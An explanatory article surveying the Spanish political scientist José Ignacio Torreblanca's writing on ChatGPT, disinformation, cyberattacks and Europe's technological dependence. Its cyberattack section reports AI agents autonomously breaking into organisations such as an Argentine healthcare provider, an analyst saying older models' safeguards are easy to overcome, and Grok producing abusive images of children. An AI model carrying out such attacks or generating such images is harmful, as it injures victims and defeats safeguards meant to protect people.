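# José Ignacio Torreblanca's writing on ChatGPT, generative AI and AI risk

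## Where did Torreblanca publish on AI, and what did his newspaper columns say?

José Ignacio Torreblanca is a Spanish political scientist and newspaper columnist who writes on the European Union, technology and power. In February 2023 he co-wrote an essay on ChatGPT, and most of his published work on technology since then is about how governments and large companies use it.

Any regular column by Torreblanca about ChatGPT would have appeared in the daily El Mundo, because he had left its competitor, the Madrid daily El País, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to UNED's *José Ignacio Torreblanca Payá*, the CV on his university's website, he was a regular contributor to El País from June 2008 to June 2018. For the last two of those years he ran the opinion section and sat on the editorial board. According to Wikipedia's *José Ignacio Torreblanca*,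 he left after Soledad Gallego-Díaz became the paper's editor in June 2018, and Máriam Martínez-Bascuñán took over his job. He joined El Mundo that September and has written a weekly opinion column there ever since.

The two newspapers are easy to mix up because Torreblanca has used the name "Café Steiner" at both. It was the title of his El País blog from 2010 to 2016. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), the think tank where he works, now describes Café Steiner as his weekly El Mundo column, though an older ECFR biography, *José Ignacio Torreblanca*, called it his El Mundo "blog". A year after ChatGPT came out, the name still appeared beside his own on a page of opinion columns by Ellakuría, Torreblanca and Méndez (2023), on subjects other than AI.

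Torreblanca may have written an occasional guest piece for El País since June 2018. His CV mentions no work for the paper after that month, but it itemises only one newspaper article, published in the Financial Times in September 2025, and refers in general terms to other Spanish outlets.

### His posts and his other outlets

Torreblanca writes about AI from a background in the study of states and institutions. His doctoral thesis was on the European Community and central and eastern Europe between 1989 and 1993, and he teaches courses on the EU at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. Wikipedia lists him as a full professor there, but UNED's own page gives his rank as *profesor titular*, one grade lower, which ECFR translates as senior lecturer.

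He set up ECFR's Madrid office and ran it until 2025, except for his two years as opinion editor. Since July 2025 he has been a distinguished policy fellow in ECFR's programme on geoeconomics and technology. He leads a project there on defending the EU from technological coercion, in which one country uses another's dependence on its technology to force it to change policy.

He also belongs to the "ideas laboratory" of AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, and to the Open Markets Institute in Brussels, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. His AESIA role puts him close to the people who apply AI law in Spain, but it doesn't make his articles agency policy.

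ECFR published the ChatGPT essay, which Torreblanca wrote with Víctor Muñoz, on 15 February 2023. It is the only publication in his CV with AI or ChatGPT in its title. His later publications discuss AI as part of wider subjects, such as digital regulation, disinformation (false or misleading content spread on purpose) and American pressure on Europe. They came out as ECFR papers, some written with his colleague Giorgos Verdi, and in journals such as *Política Exterior* in Madrid and the Brazilian *CEBRI Journal*. The Spanish defence ministry also published Torreblanca (2026), a paper in *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology* that lists AI among its keywords and discusses Europe's dependence on the United States and China for critical technology.

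Those outlets are mostly for policy professionals. A general reader in Spain would be more likely to come across him in Café Steiner, where the record is thinnest. His El Mundo columns from the ChatGPT years were not accessible, so it is unknown whether and how they deal with AI, including its effect on jobs, the calls for a pause in 2023 and for a slowdown in September 2026, and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). A weekly column amounts to about two hundred pieces between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2026, so it would be a mistake to assume he never discussed AI in them.

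### What Spanish readers were getting

It is easier to find out what other writers were telling the same public, at least from samples. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. It is the best-known example of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request.

Six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Martínez (2023) introduced it to readers of the daily ABC in *Una inteligencia artificial responde*, describing an "unstoppable revolution" that promised to change the world and what people understand by work. In the article, Gibert, a researcher at the AI centre of the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, explained that machine learning means building systems that learn to make predictions or recognise patterns, and that improve by themselves as they accumulate experience from data. Gibert added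 that this is why even a developer finds it hard to understand an AI's algorithm completely.

The headline of the ABC article was an assurance from the chatbot that it had no hidden agenda or bad intentions. This is very weak evidence about the system, because a language model trained to give agreeable answers will produce such a sentence whether or not it is true. The opacity Gibert pointed out is one reason nobody could simply look inside the system to check.

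In *Flujo de opinión en cinco diarios en los 100 primeros días*, González-Arias and López-García (2023) tracked opinion on ChatGPT in five newspapers over the hundred days after its launch, from 30 November 2022 to about 10 March 2023. The ECFR essay by Torreblanca and Muñoz appeared during this period, on day 77. The argument about pausing AI began later in March, so the study covers how newspapers first received ChatGPT but not how they responded to the demand to stop building more powerful chatbots.

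That demand came in an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's original model. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. If the laboratories did not stop promptly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

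The letter called for a six-month halt, which the leading laboratories did not observe. Its case combined several worries that people often discuss separately: whether machines should be allowed to flood the public with propaganda and falsehood, whether all jobs should be automated away, and whether anyone should build minds that might outnumber and replace humans. One can accept the first worry and reject the last, or accept them all and still think the halt would do little about any of them.

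Torreblanca's own newspaper covered the dispute on 4 April 2023, on page 2, under the banner "the great challenge of AI". Terrasa (2023), in *Cómo regular el auge de la IA*, began with Russell's warning, then three years old, that creating a superior intelligence might be the greatest event in human history and also the last. The article then turned to scientists who wanted nothing to do with what the introduction called "catastrophism". One of their objections, that halting development is not the solution, went into the headline. The rest of the headline asked how to regulate the rise of AI, so a reader who got no further than the top of the page would have come away with regulation as the sensible course and a halt as the wrong one. (One of the people Terrasa quotes is called José Ignacio. He is José Ignacio Latorre, a physicist, and his words should not end up under Torreblanca's name.)

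El Mundo's introduction also paired the letter with Italy's block on ChatGPT, which obscures how different the two measures were. The Italian data protection authority acted at the end of March over privacy. It questioned OpenAI's legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and the lack of any check on users' ages. OpenAI made changes and the service returned within about a month. The block applied existing law to one product, while the letter asked every laboratory to hold back from systems that did not yet exist, because of harms that had mostly not happened yet. That request is much harder to argue for and to enforce.

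By the autumn of 2026 the argument in the Spanish press had moved on somewhat, but distrust of apocalyptic talk remained. On 14 September the philosopher Antonio Diéguez published the essay *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* in *Letras Libres*, a magazine that has also carried Torreblanca's writing on Europe. Diéguez (2026) argues that the real danger is the elite that controls AI. He thinks this elite stirs up fear of the apocalypse so that it can go on acting without regulation.

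Diéguez's reading is a claim about motives, which is difficult to test, and the 2023 letter doesn't fit it well. Many of the signatories were academics with no AI company to protect, and the letter asked governments to intervene. Musk's signature fits the reading better, since he launched his own AI company that July. The two dangers could also exist together, because a small group could exaggerate a real risk for its own benefit.

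Six weeks later, the economist Juan Iranzo took a different view in the online newspaper *The Objective*. In *La IA no nos aniquilará, pero puede arruinarnos* ("AI will not annihilate us, but it can ruin us"), Iranzo (2026) points out that new technologies have generally brought large benefits after an initial period of criticism, fear and rejection. He thinks leadership in AI will depend as much on who can generate talent, regulation, trust and freedom as on who develops the most advanced models. The historical pattern is a fair reply to people who expect every new machine to destroy work for good, but a weaker one to Russell, who worries about something more intelligent than its makers, for which earlier technologies offer no precedent.

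## What did he conclude about ChatGPT in February 2023?

Torreblanca and his co-author Víctor Muñoz concluded that ChatGPT would shake up the technology industry, but that nobody could yet say how it would affect the balance of power between states. They were more definite about particular dangers, mainly cheaper disinformation and easier cyberattacks. Their short essay, *Insights from an AI author*, doesn't distinguish between their views, so its claims belong to both. According to ECFR, Muñoz is an engineer who became the Colombian government's first chief information officer in 2018 and later ran the president's office.

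### The interview with ChatGPT

The authors joked that their questions were perhaps too hard for a human, so they asked ChatGPT four of them and printed the answers, edited for length.

They first asked what the geopolitical consequences of ChatGPT were. The answer was that it had none, because political consequences come from human decisions and actions. They then asked whether it could reinforce American dominance over China in technology. The answer was that one could see it that way, since OpenAI is American, but that many countries contribute to AI and a large effect on world politics was unlikely.

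The reply on military use was that armed forces could use ChatGPT for reports, translations and communications, that military AI was "highly regulated", and that the decision lay with governments. The answer on disinformation was a plain yes, because a model trained on false information may repeat it and because people can use fluent machine-written text to spread falsehoods faster and more widely than others can rebut them.

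Torreblanca and Muñoz found ChatGPT's answers unsatisfying. They wrote that it seemed "anxious to downplay its role" and to stress that humans were still in charge. They concluded that either it wasn't yet good enough to replace geopolitical analysts ("phew!") or it had something to hide ("uh-oh!"). Their verdict fits the first three answers much better than the fourth, which acknowledged and explained the danger.

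Another possible explanation for ChatGPT's bland answers is the way a chatbot produces them. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, a language model predicts words from the words that came before. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers, which pushed it towards careful, inoffensive replies. The program does not study its own effects on the world at any point in this process. Its training text ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it had no reporting about ChatGPT to draw on. Its bland answers are no better as evidence than the chatbot's assurance in ABC that it had no hidden agenda.

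The wording of the question matters too. GZERO Media's *Why is artificial intelligence a geopolitical risk?* also put its question to a chatbot, for an article on the top risks of 2023, and got the opposite result. The reply listed new weapons, surveillance and interference in elections, and the writer found such candour "quite troubling". But that question assumed that AI was a risk and concerned AI in general, while Torreblanca and Muñoz had asked about one product, and each reply roughly followed the framing of its question.

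Giving ChatGPT a task is more informative than asking it about itself, because only a task can show whether its safeguards work when someone tries to misuse it. Three weeks before the essay came out, Fortune (2023) reported that analysts at NewsGuard, a firm that monitors online misinformation, had asked ChatGPT to write propaganda. It produced text in the style of Russian state media and of the Chinese government, though it refused in several cases.

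One of the printed answers also contained the claim that military AI was highly regulated, which Torreblanca and Muñoz could have checked. This was not true in February 2023. No treaty dealt specifically with military AI, and the AI Act that the EU adopted the following year exempts systems built solely for military purposes. OpenAI's usage policy did forbid military use at the time, but the company removed that blanket ban in January 2024. Torreblanca and Muñoz didn't correct the answer or return to military uses in their own argument.

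They ended the essay by promising to keep putting these questions to ChatGPT and other chatbots, and to tell readers if the answers grew "more revealing". There is no sign that they did. The essay is the only piece ECFR lists for Muñoz, and none of the later work it lists for Torreblanca looks like a sequel. A sequel might not have been very useful anyway. Newer models would give fuller answers because their training data includes years of commentary on ChatGPT, but those answers would only summarize the commentary better and wouldn't reveal anything that was hidden in 2023.

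### Companies, Chinese competition and European law

In the second half of the essay, Torreblanca and Muñoz give their own analysis, starting with business. Much of the early discussion of ChatGPT was about whether Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, could use it to break Google's hold on internet search, in an advertising market that they valued at $696 billion. They thought the outcome would matter little outside the industry, because American dominance would continue "with a new logo" if one American company replaced another. They expected profound geopolitical effects if a Chinese company won instead.

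Their Chinese example was Baidu, which had announced a chatbot for March 2023. They mistakenly called it an e-commerce giant, a description that fits Alibaba. Baidu is a search company, and saying so would have strengthened their example, because they had just described a contest over search and Baidu holds roughly the place in Chinese search that Google holds elsewhere.

This argument assumes that the leading company's nationality matters most. That is reasonable when customers depend on the company's servers, because its government can then order it to cut foreigners off or hand over their data. It is less convincing when a company publishes its models for anyone to download. Chinese developers have since done this on a large scale, and their models can have effects abroad even if no Chinese company dominates the market.

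The authors expected the EU to face a familiar dilemma, with American companies moving fast while Europe looked at the technology "through regulatory eyes". They also expected language models to conflict with EU rules in several areas. They cited the privacy expert Alexander Hanff, who had warned that scraping the internet for training data was unlawful. They also mentioned doubts about whether developers could remove a person's information from a model, as Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) requires, or respect intellectual property.

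The prediction of a clash held up well. Italy blocked ChatGPT about six weeks later, and in November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics. Hanff's claim was too sweeping, though. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that developers may have a lawful basis for training on personal data without consent, depending on the case. The essay also introduced Hanff as a member of the board, but the board consists of the heads of data protection authorities, and he belonged to its pool of outside experts. Torreblanca later changed his emphasis, concluding in *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* (2025) that leadership in regulation was not enough.

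The essay's only statistic about ChatGPT itself is that 15 to 20 per cent of its results were "hallucinations", which Torreblanca and Muñoz defined as false, incomplete or misleading answers. That definition is broad, because most people use the word for content that the model has made up, and nearly any short answer is incomplete in some way. Torreblanca and Muñoz also didn't say what kind of question the figure applied to. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a 2025 article in Harvard's misinformation journal, reports that even the best tools produce some false information but that the rate varies a lot by topic. In one case, on scientific subjects with a broad consensus, ChatGPT invented only 0.6 per cent of its academic references. The figure of 15 to 20 per cent is therefore best read as a rough warning from early 2023 that users should check ChatGPT's answers.

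The essay describes the effects it lists as "quite speculative" and says AI has a long way to go. It does not mention human extinction, and it mentions employment only in the joke about analysts. It appeared five weeks before the open letter calling for a pause. According to Marichal (2024), in *El peligro de la inteligencia artificial para la democracia*, 27,535 people had signed that letter two months later.

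### The forecast on disinformation

Torreblanca and Muñoz expected AI to make disinformation campaigns "more widespread and realistic than ever". They thought extremists and authoritarian governments would use the new tools to weaken trust in democracy faster and more efficiently than defenders could respond. They also expected automated lobbying, in which a program writes letters to legislators or simulates a grassroots campaign.

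They correctly predicted who would try to use these models for covert influence. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert campaigns that used its models and were run by operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It also said that using the models had not meaningfully increased the campaigns' audience.

Fakes also reached voters. In January 2024, before the New Hampshire primary, a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win easily.

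There was less AI-generated misinformation in 2024 than many people had feared. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 known uses of AI in elections that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that someone could have made content similar to the deceptive examples without AI at little cost. In their view, falsehoods had never been scarce. People believe false stories that suit them, and a crude fake works about as well as a polished one.

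Romania's experience supports them. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence documents described coordinated accounts and paid promotion on TikTok. This was the kind of serious attack on an election that the essay warned about, but it relied mainly on distributing content, and older techniques were enough for that.

Both counts cover only cases that somebody noticed, and Meta has an interest in a low number. Machine-written text, which is what ChatGPT produced in 2023, is much harder to recognise than faked voices and videos, which attract attention, so nobody knows how much of it circulated.

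More recent experiments also suggest that the danger may lie in tailored argument, which the authors didn't discuss. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, researchers had voters in three countries talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate. In the United States, a single conversation with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around ten points. The participants had agreed to the conversation, which most voters usually wouldn't, so these numbers are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what campaigns have achieved. Still, the shifts are large for political persuasion, and they came more from tailored argument than from mass-produced falsehoods.

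Automated lobbying was already possible when the essay appeared. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points. This suggests that legislators' offices could not reliably tell the two apart, though the experiment doesn't show whether such emails change votes.

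### The forecast on cyberattacks

Torreblanca and Muñoz thought defenders in cybersecurity could use language models to help write code, watch for suspicious activity and manage incidents. They thought attackers could use them to find weaknesses in "outdated platforms", or to write emails that impersonate real people and trick the reader into giving up a password or installing malware.

Official assessments made the same points over the next two years. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI was making attackers better at reconnaissance and at manipulating people. In May 2025 it expected that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, the "outdated platforms" mentioned in the essay.

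On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, but their attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. They were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model carry out the steps of an attack by itself, which security teams had designed to test their own defences. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

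The authors identified the right targets, but they imagined a person typing questions into a chatbot. By 2026, attackers were delegating entire attacks to AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without specifying which services to try or how to survey the network. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it inject commands into the organisation's database.

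Johnson's report also bears on the essay's argument about China. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the safeguards on older models are "easy to overcome", and that the right software can turn even a freely available Chinese model such as DeepSeek into a strong hacking tool. Torreblanca and Muñoz had tied the geopolitical effects to a Chinese company becoming dominant, but Loui's example requires only a cheap model that anyone can download.

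The authors didn't say which side would gain more from AI in cybersecurity. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives attackers the near-term advantage, and David Chismon, an NCSC official, has said the same, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. But defenders are gaining too. Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that the developers of Linux, which most servers run on, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. AI was helping people find and repair such flaws faster.

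That report also said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that exploitation had risen markedly in September. The two statements may be compatible, since the first concerned the flood of newly discovered flaws and the second involved old ones that organisations had never fixed. The agency therefore advised standard security practice, which it said would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

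## How does he connect AI with democracy and the US–China race?

In his longer texts, Torreblanca treats AI mainly as something states can use against each other. He argues that Europe depends on American companies for AI and the chips and data centres it runs on, and that Washington can use this dependence to put pressure on European laws and elections. He concludes that the EU needs its own technology as well as rules.

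He makes the argument most fully in two papers that share much of their text. *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology*, the Spanish defence ministry paper, came out in May 2026. *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* is in the October to December 2025 issue of the *CEBRI Journal*, although he didn't submit it until January 2026. Both therefore describe the world roughly as it was at the start of 2026.

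### AI as a source of state power

In the Spanish paper, Torreblanca treats technology as a basis of state power on a par with territory, population and natural resources. About seven thousand years ago, irrigation and intensive farming produced the surpluses that supported the first bureaucracies and professional armies. In the nineteenth century, steamships, machine guns and quinine let Europeans conquer Africa at low cost. In the same century, Western powers repeatedly defeated China, which had not adopted the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. He thinks the memory of those defeats helps explain why China's leaders now treat AI and advanced chips as a matter of survival.

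He expects the countries that master AI to write most of the rules of the twenty-first century, but he says AI has not yet decisively changed the balance of power. He and Muñoz made a similar point about ChatGPT in 2023.

Torreblanca cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) only for the point that technologies tend to spread, but the book points to a different conclusion from his. It argues that countries rose to the top more by spreading new technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them first. If Ding is right, Europe could do fairly well with AI made elsewhere, as long as its companies used it widely and nobody could cut off their access.

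Torreblanca worries a great deal about that last condition, because private companies own so much of the equipment. Governments could convert car factories to military production during the Second World War, but no European government could quickly replace its cloud computing services, satellite networks or supply of advanced chips. He compares Europe's dependence on others for AI models, data centres and chips to its old dependence on oil and gas from Russia and the Middle East.

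He also stresses how fast AI spreads, writing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in five months while the telephone took a century. The Reuters article he cites gave an estimate of two months.

His account of military AI comes from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's nuclear weapons and knew what they did, so they could share a theory of deterrence and later agree on limits. Nobody understands the limits of AI that well, and a state might gain most by hiding a capability and using it in a surprise attack. Torreblanca concludes that the world needs a theory of deterrence for AI and international rules to prevent escalation. The contrast with nuclear weapons is slightly overstated, since satellites can spot the huge data centres that train the strongest models, but a finished model is a file that a state can copy and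 run in secret.

By his account, the United States covers nearly every layer of the technology, from satellites and undersea cables to cloud services and advanced AI. But it still relies on the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the machines that print advanced chips, and on China, which dominates the mining and refining of rare earths. China leads in some strategic technologies after years of planning, state investment and industrial espionage. Its main weakness is making advanced chips, though he thinks it is catching up.

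He adds that China has exported surveillance technology to more than sixty countries. That figure comes from researcher Steven Feldstein's 2019 count of AI surveillance, so it's now rather old.

### How dependence becomes political pressure

In the CEBRI article, Torreblanca says American pressure on Europe came in stages. Washington first persuaded European governments to drop Chinese suppliers, particularly for 5G mobile networks, which he says deprived them of alternatives. It then used Europe's dependence on American technology to contest EU rules and seek exemptions for its companies. As the rivalry with China intensified, it pressed the EU to align its standards with American ones. The 5G example is odd because the main alternatives to China's Huawei are Ericsson and Nokia, both European.

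Most of Torreblanca's evidence that Washington or an American company can cut off services Europe needs comes from outside AI. Reuters reported that in September 2022 Elon Musk ordered restrictions on Starlink satellite coverage that Ukrainian forces were using, though Musk's company called the report inaccurate. After the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the court's prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court as a whole, but that hardly weakens Torreblanca's point, because an American order still affected an official in The Hague.

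His third case is closer to AI. He says American pressure led the Dutch government to stop ASML exporting its extreme ultraviolet machines, which are indispensable for making the most advanced chips. But the January 2024 newspaper report he cites was about an older type of machine. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship the extreme ultraviolet type to China. Washington still influenced what a European company could sell for both types of machine.

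A better example for AI would have been the export rules that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, which would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to more than half of the EU's members. According to a policy brief republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles, Washington only wanted to stop chips leaking to China, not to punish these countries or strike a deal with them. The brief also raises the possibility of the United States selling Europe inferior AI models. The Trump administration scrapped the rules in May 2025 before they took effect, but the episode shows that Europe can lose access to AI hardware without being the target.

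Torreblanca thinks the pressure now extends to who governs in Europe. He says the US national security strategy of December 2025 openly legitimised using American technological superiority to transform European politics. The strategy did call for "cultivating resistance" to Europe's current course inside European countries, and separately for American technology and standards to lead the world. It didn't say that technological leadership should be used to cultivate that resistance, so the link is Torreblanca's inference.

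His main long-term remedy is for Europe to build its own capacity in AI, chips, cloud computing and supercomputers. Since this will take years, he also wants tools that work sooner:

- trade measures, which could hurt because the United States sells Europe more digital services than it buys
- tougher competition policy against the largest platforms
- common EU funding for strategic technology
- security rules that favour European suppliers or exclude some foreign ones

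The EU already restricts some Chinese companies because Chinese law obliges them to help the intelligence services. Torreblanca argues that American law has a comparable reach abroad, so the EU should assess American suppliers for the same risk. He also wants strict enforcement of the EU's digital laws and better protection of elections from online interference.

### Musk's X and the digital omnibus

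The most concrete example of algorithms affecting democracy in these texts is the way X ranks posts. X uses machine learning to choose what each user sees, so its owner can influence public debate without deleting anything. In ECFR's *Big tech, Donald Trump, and “techno-imperialism”* (January 2025), Torreblanca argues that Musk's support on X for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) amounted to indirect election financing, because other parties would have had to pay a fortune for the same exposure. He wants election law to treat such amplification as political activism.

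He admits it is hard to tell how many votes this kind of interference wins. In Germany it didn't visibly change the result. The AfD had about 19 per cent in the polls before Musk endorsed it in December 2024 and won 20.8 per cent two months later.

There is better evidence that X's ranking can affect opinions. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. They reported in *Nature* in 2026 that switching to the ranked feed moved people towards more conservative positions on some issues, while switching away from it had no comparable effect.

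Critics in the United States say EU platform rules are censorship. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Price argued that the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and "systemic risks", turns American companies into "little more than a censorship squad". Torreblanca replies that the real issue is the unchecked political power of technology billionaires. His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a law aimed at powerful companies can still lead them to delete lawful posts out of caution.

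However, the first fine under the DSA gives the critics little support, because none of the findings was about X refusing to remove a post. Geese (2025) explains in *Europe Fined X, But It's Still Avoiding the Real Threat to Democracy* that the Commission fined X €120 million for using a deceptive verification checkmark, failing to be transparent about advertising and obstructing researchers who wanted data.

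Torreblanca returned to the subject of X in 2026. ECFR's *Musk's War on European Democracy* begins with Musk's campaign against Britain, in which he called the prime minister a criminal, backed a far-right party and amplified fabricated statistics about rapes by migrants. Musk doesn't need generative AI for this propaganda because he is very rich and has a huge audience.

Generative AI caused a different kind of harm on X, where users in late 2025 and early 2026 could ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. An EU ban on such tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or to enforce the rules it already has.

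Torreblanca had argued for enforcement a year earlier, when the European Commission proposed its "digital omnibus". This package would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, and give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring. In ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*, which had funding from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, he accepts that overlapping rules take up European firms' time and money. But he thinks the package weakens privacy and AI safety rules in the name of simplification, while the EU fails to enforce the laws it has. He cites slow privacy enforcement in Ireland, where many American companies have their European headquarters, and uneven enforcement of the DSA.

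He also thinks the omnibus failed as diplomacy. When EU officials presented it on 24 November 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, dismissed it. He tied any cut in the 50 per cent tariffs on European steel and aluminium to the EU weakening the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms. Torreblanca concludes that concessions only lead to further demands.

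One meeting is weak evidence for a general rule about how Washington negotiates, but Washington did put pressure on Europe. According to Trialoog's *Digital Omnibus*, the State Department had told American diplomats to build opposition to the DSA, and officials had suggested visa bans for European regulators. In December 2025 the department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the law, from entering the United States.

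### Do European rules hold back European AI?

Many critics think Europe is mostly to blame for its own dependence. The technology writer Mike Masnick quotes an April 2026 *Economist* column arguing that decades of over-regulation left European businesses unable to compete, so Europeans imported what they couldn't build quickly at home. The columnist also mocked the EU for boasting about regulating AI in 2021, before the public had tried ChatGPT.

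Some evidence supports part of this. According to Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), research shows that the GDPR reduced investment in digital services in the EU and helped concentrate user data in the largest technology companies. The second effect is awkward for Torreblanca, who defends the EU's digital laws partly as protection against those companies.

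In the omnibus commentary, he blames Europe's innovation gap less on regulation than on barriers between national markets inside the EU and the flow of European savings and skilled people to the United States. He adds that a few dominant American companies stifle innovation by keeping out newcomers.

The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* reports a supporting argument from Anu Bradford, a legal scholar whose work Torreblanca cites. Europe had almost no meaningful technology regulation before 2010, while Google, Amazon and Meta were growing, yet it produced no giants of its own. US start-ups also raise money worth about 0.74 per cent of GDP, compared with 0.35 per cent in Britain and Ireland, Europe's best-performing region.

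Bradford's argument shows that light regulation is not enough to produce a company like Google, but it doesn't show that heavier regulation is harmless. The AI Act probably doesn't explain why Europe fell behind in AI, because its obligations for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American and Chinese companies were already well ahead. The Act could still make catching up harder, but loosening the rules may not help European companies much. The Jacques Delors Centre paper *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* warns that looser rules could entrench foreign companies in the markets they already dominate.

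### The cost of sovereignty and the need for partners

Torreblanca calls European alternatives in chips, cloud computing and AI "extremely costly", but gives no cost estimate in either of his two papers. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, the EU planned to invest €20 billion over five years in AI factories, which are computing centres for developing AI. That was less than a tenth of what the three biggest American cloud providers planned to invest in 2025 alone.

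The EU has since gone further with a package to strengthen capacity in chips and AI, which Asensio (2026) describes in *Soberanía tecnológica*. But the willingness to pay is in doubt. In *La soberanía digital* (2026), an El Español columnist complains that everyone venerates digital sovereignty but nobody wants to fund it. Torreblanca's answer is common EU financing, which is what governments find hardest to agree on.

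Other critics see protectionism. Prosperity Institute's *The EU's Tech Crackdown* lists the AI Act among policies that it says have limited American companies and raised money from them with poor results. Some of Torreblanca's remedies are protectionist, since rules that favour European suppliers shut out cheaper or better foreign ones. He justifies them on security grounds. In *Control-Alt-Deliver*, a 2024 ECFR policy brief, he and Giorgos Verdi acknowledged that economic security can slow technological progress. Whether the security is worth the slowdown depends heavily on how likely Washington is to cut Europe off, and for how long. He gives examples of what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

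He agrees with critics that cooperation matters as much as rivalry, at least among friendly countries. In an earlier commentary for ECFR, he argued that the EU should accept interdependence as desirable and cultivate it with allies. In the CEBRI article, he proposes working with other middle powers, such as Brazil, and coordinating AI rules through the OECD, the G7 and the G20.

Cooperation with the United States is harder to fit into his argument. In 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains for chips and AI. Godin (2026), in *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, sees this as confirmation that Europe is on Washington's technological periphery. Joining could also give Europe more secure supplies in the short term, which Torreblanca says it will need while it builds its own.

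He adopts Kissinger's warning about the military danger of AI, but his proposals do little to address it. Rules to prevent escalation would have to include both the United States and China, and the G20 is the only body he names that includes both. Even a fully sovereign Europe would be exposed to an AI arms race between the United States and China.

### The race at the end of 2026

Torreblanca describes an unprecedented trend towards two incompatible technological blocs. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. He was right about who the two main competitors are, but the blocs are much less separate than he suggests.

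American companies are building on Chinese AI models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The Record reported in November 2026, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, that the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work. Their concern about depending on a rival's technology is very similar to Torreblanca's concern about Europe.

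Technology has also moved in the other direction. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. So it isn't clearly an example of the "industrial espionage" that Torreblanca gives as one reason for China's rise.

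Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters reports that an American official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency it was one of several factors. If the official is right, China's progress still depends partly on access to American models, and the country is less self-sufficient than Torreblanca's account implies.

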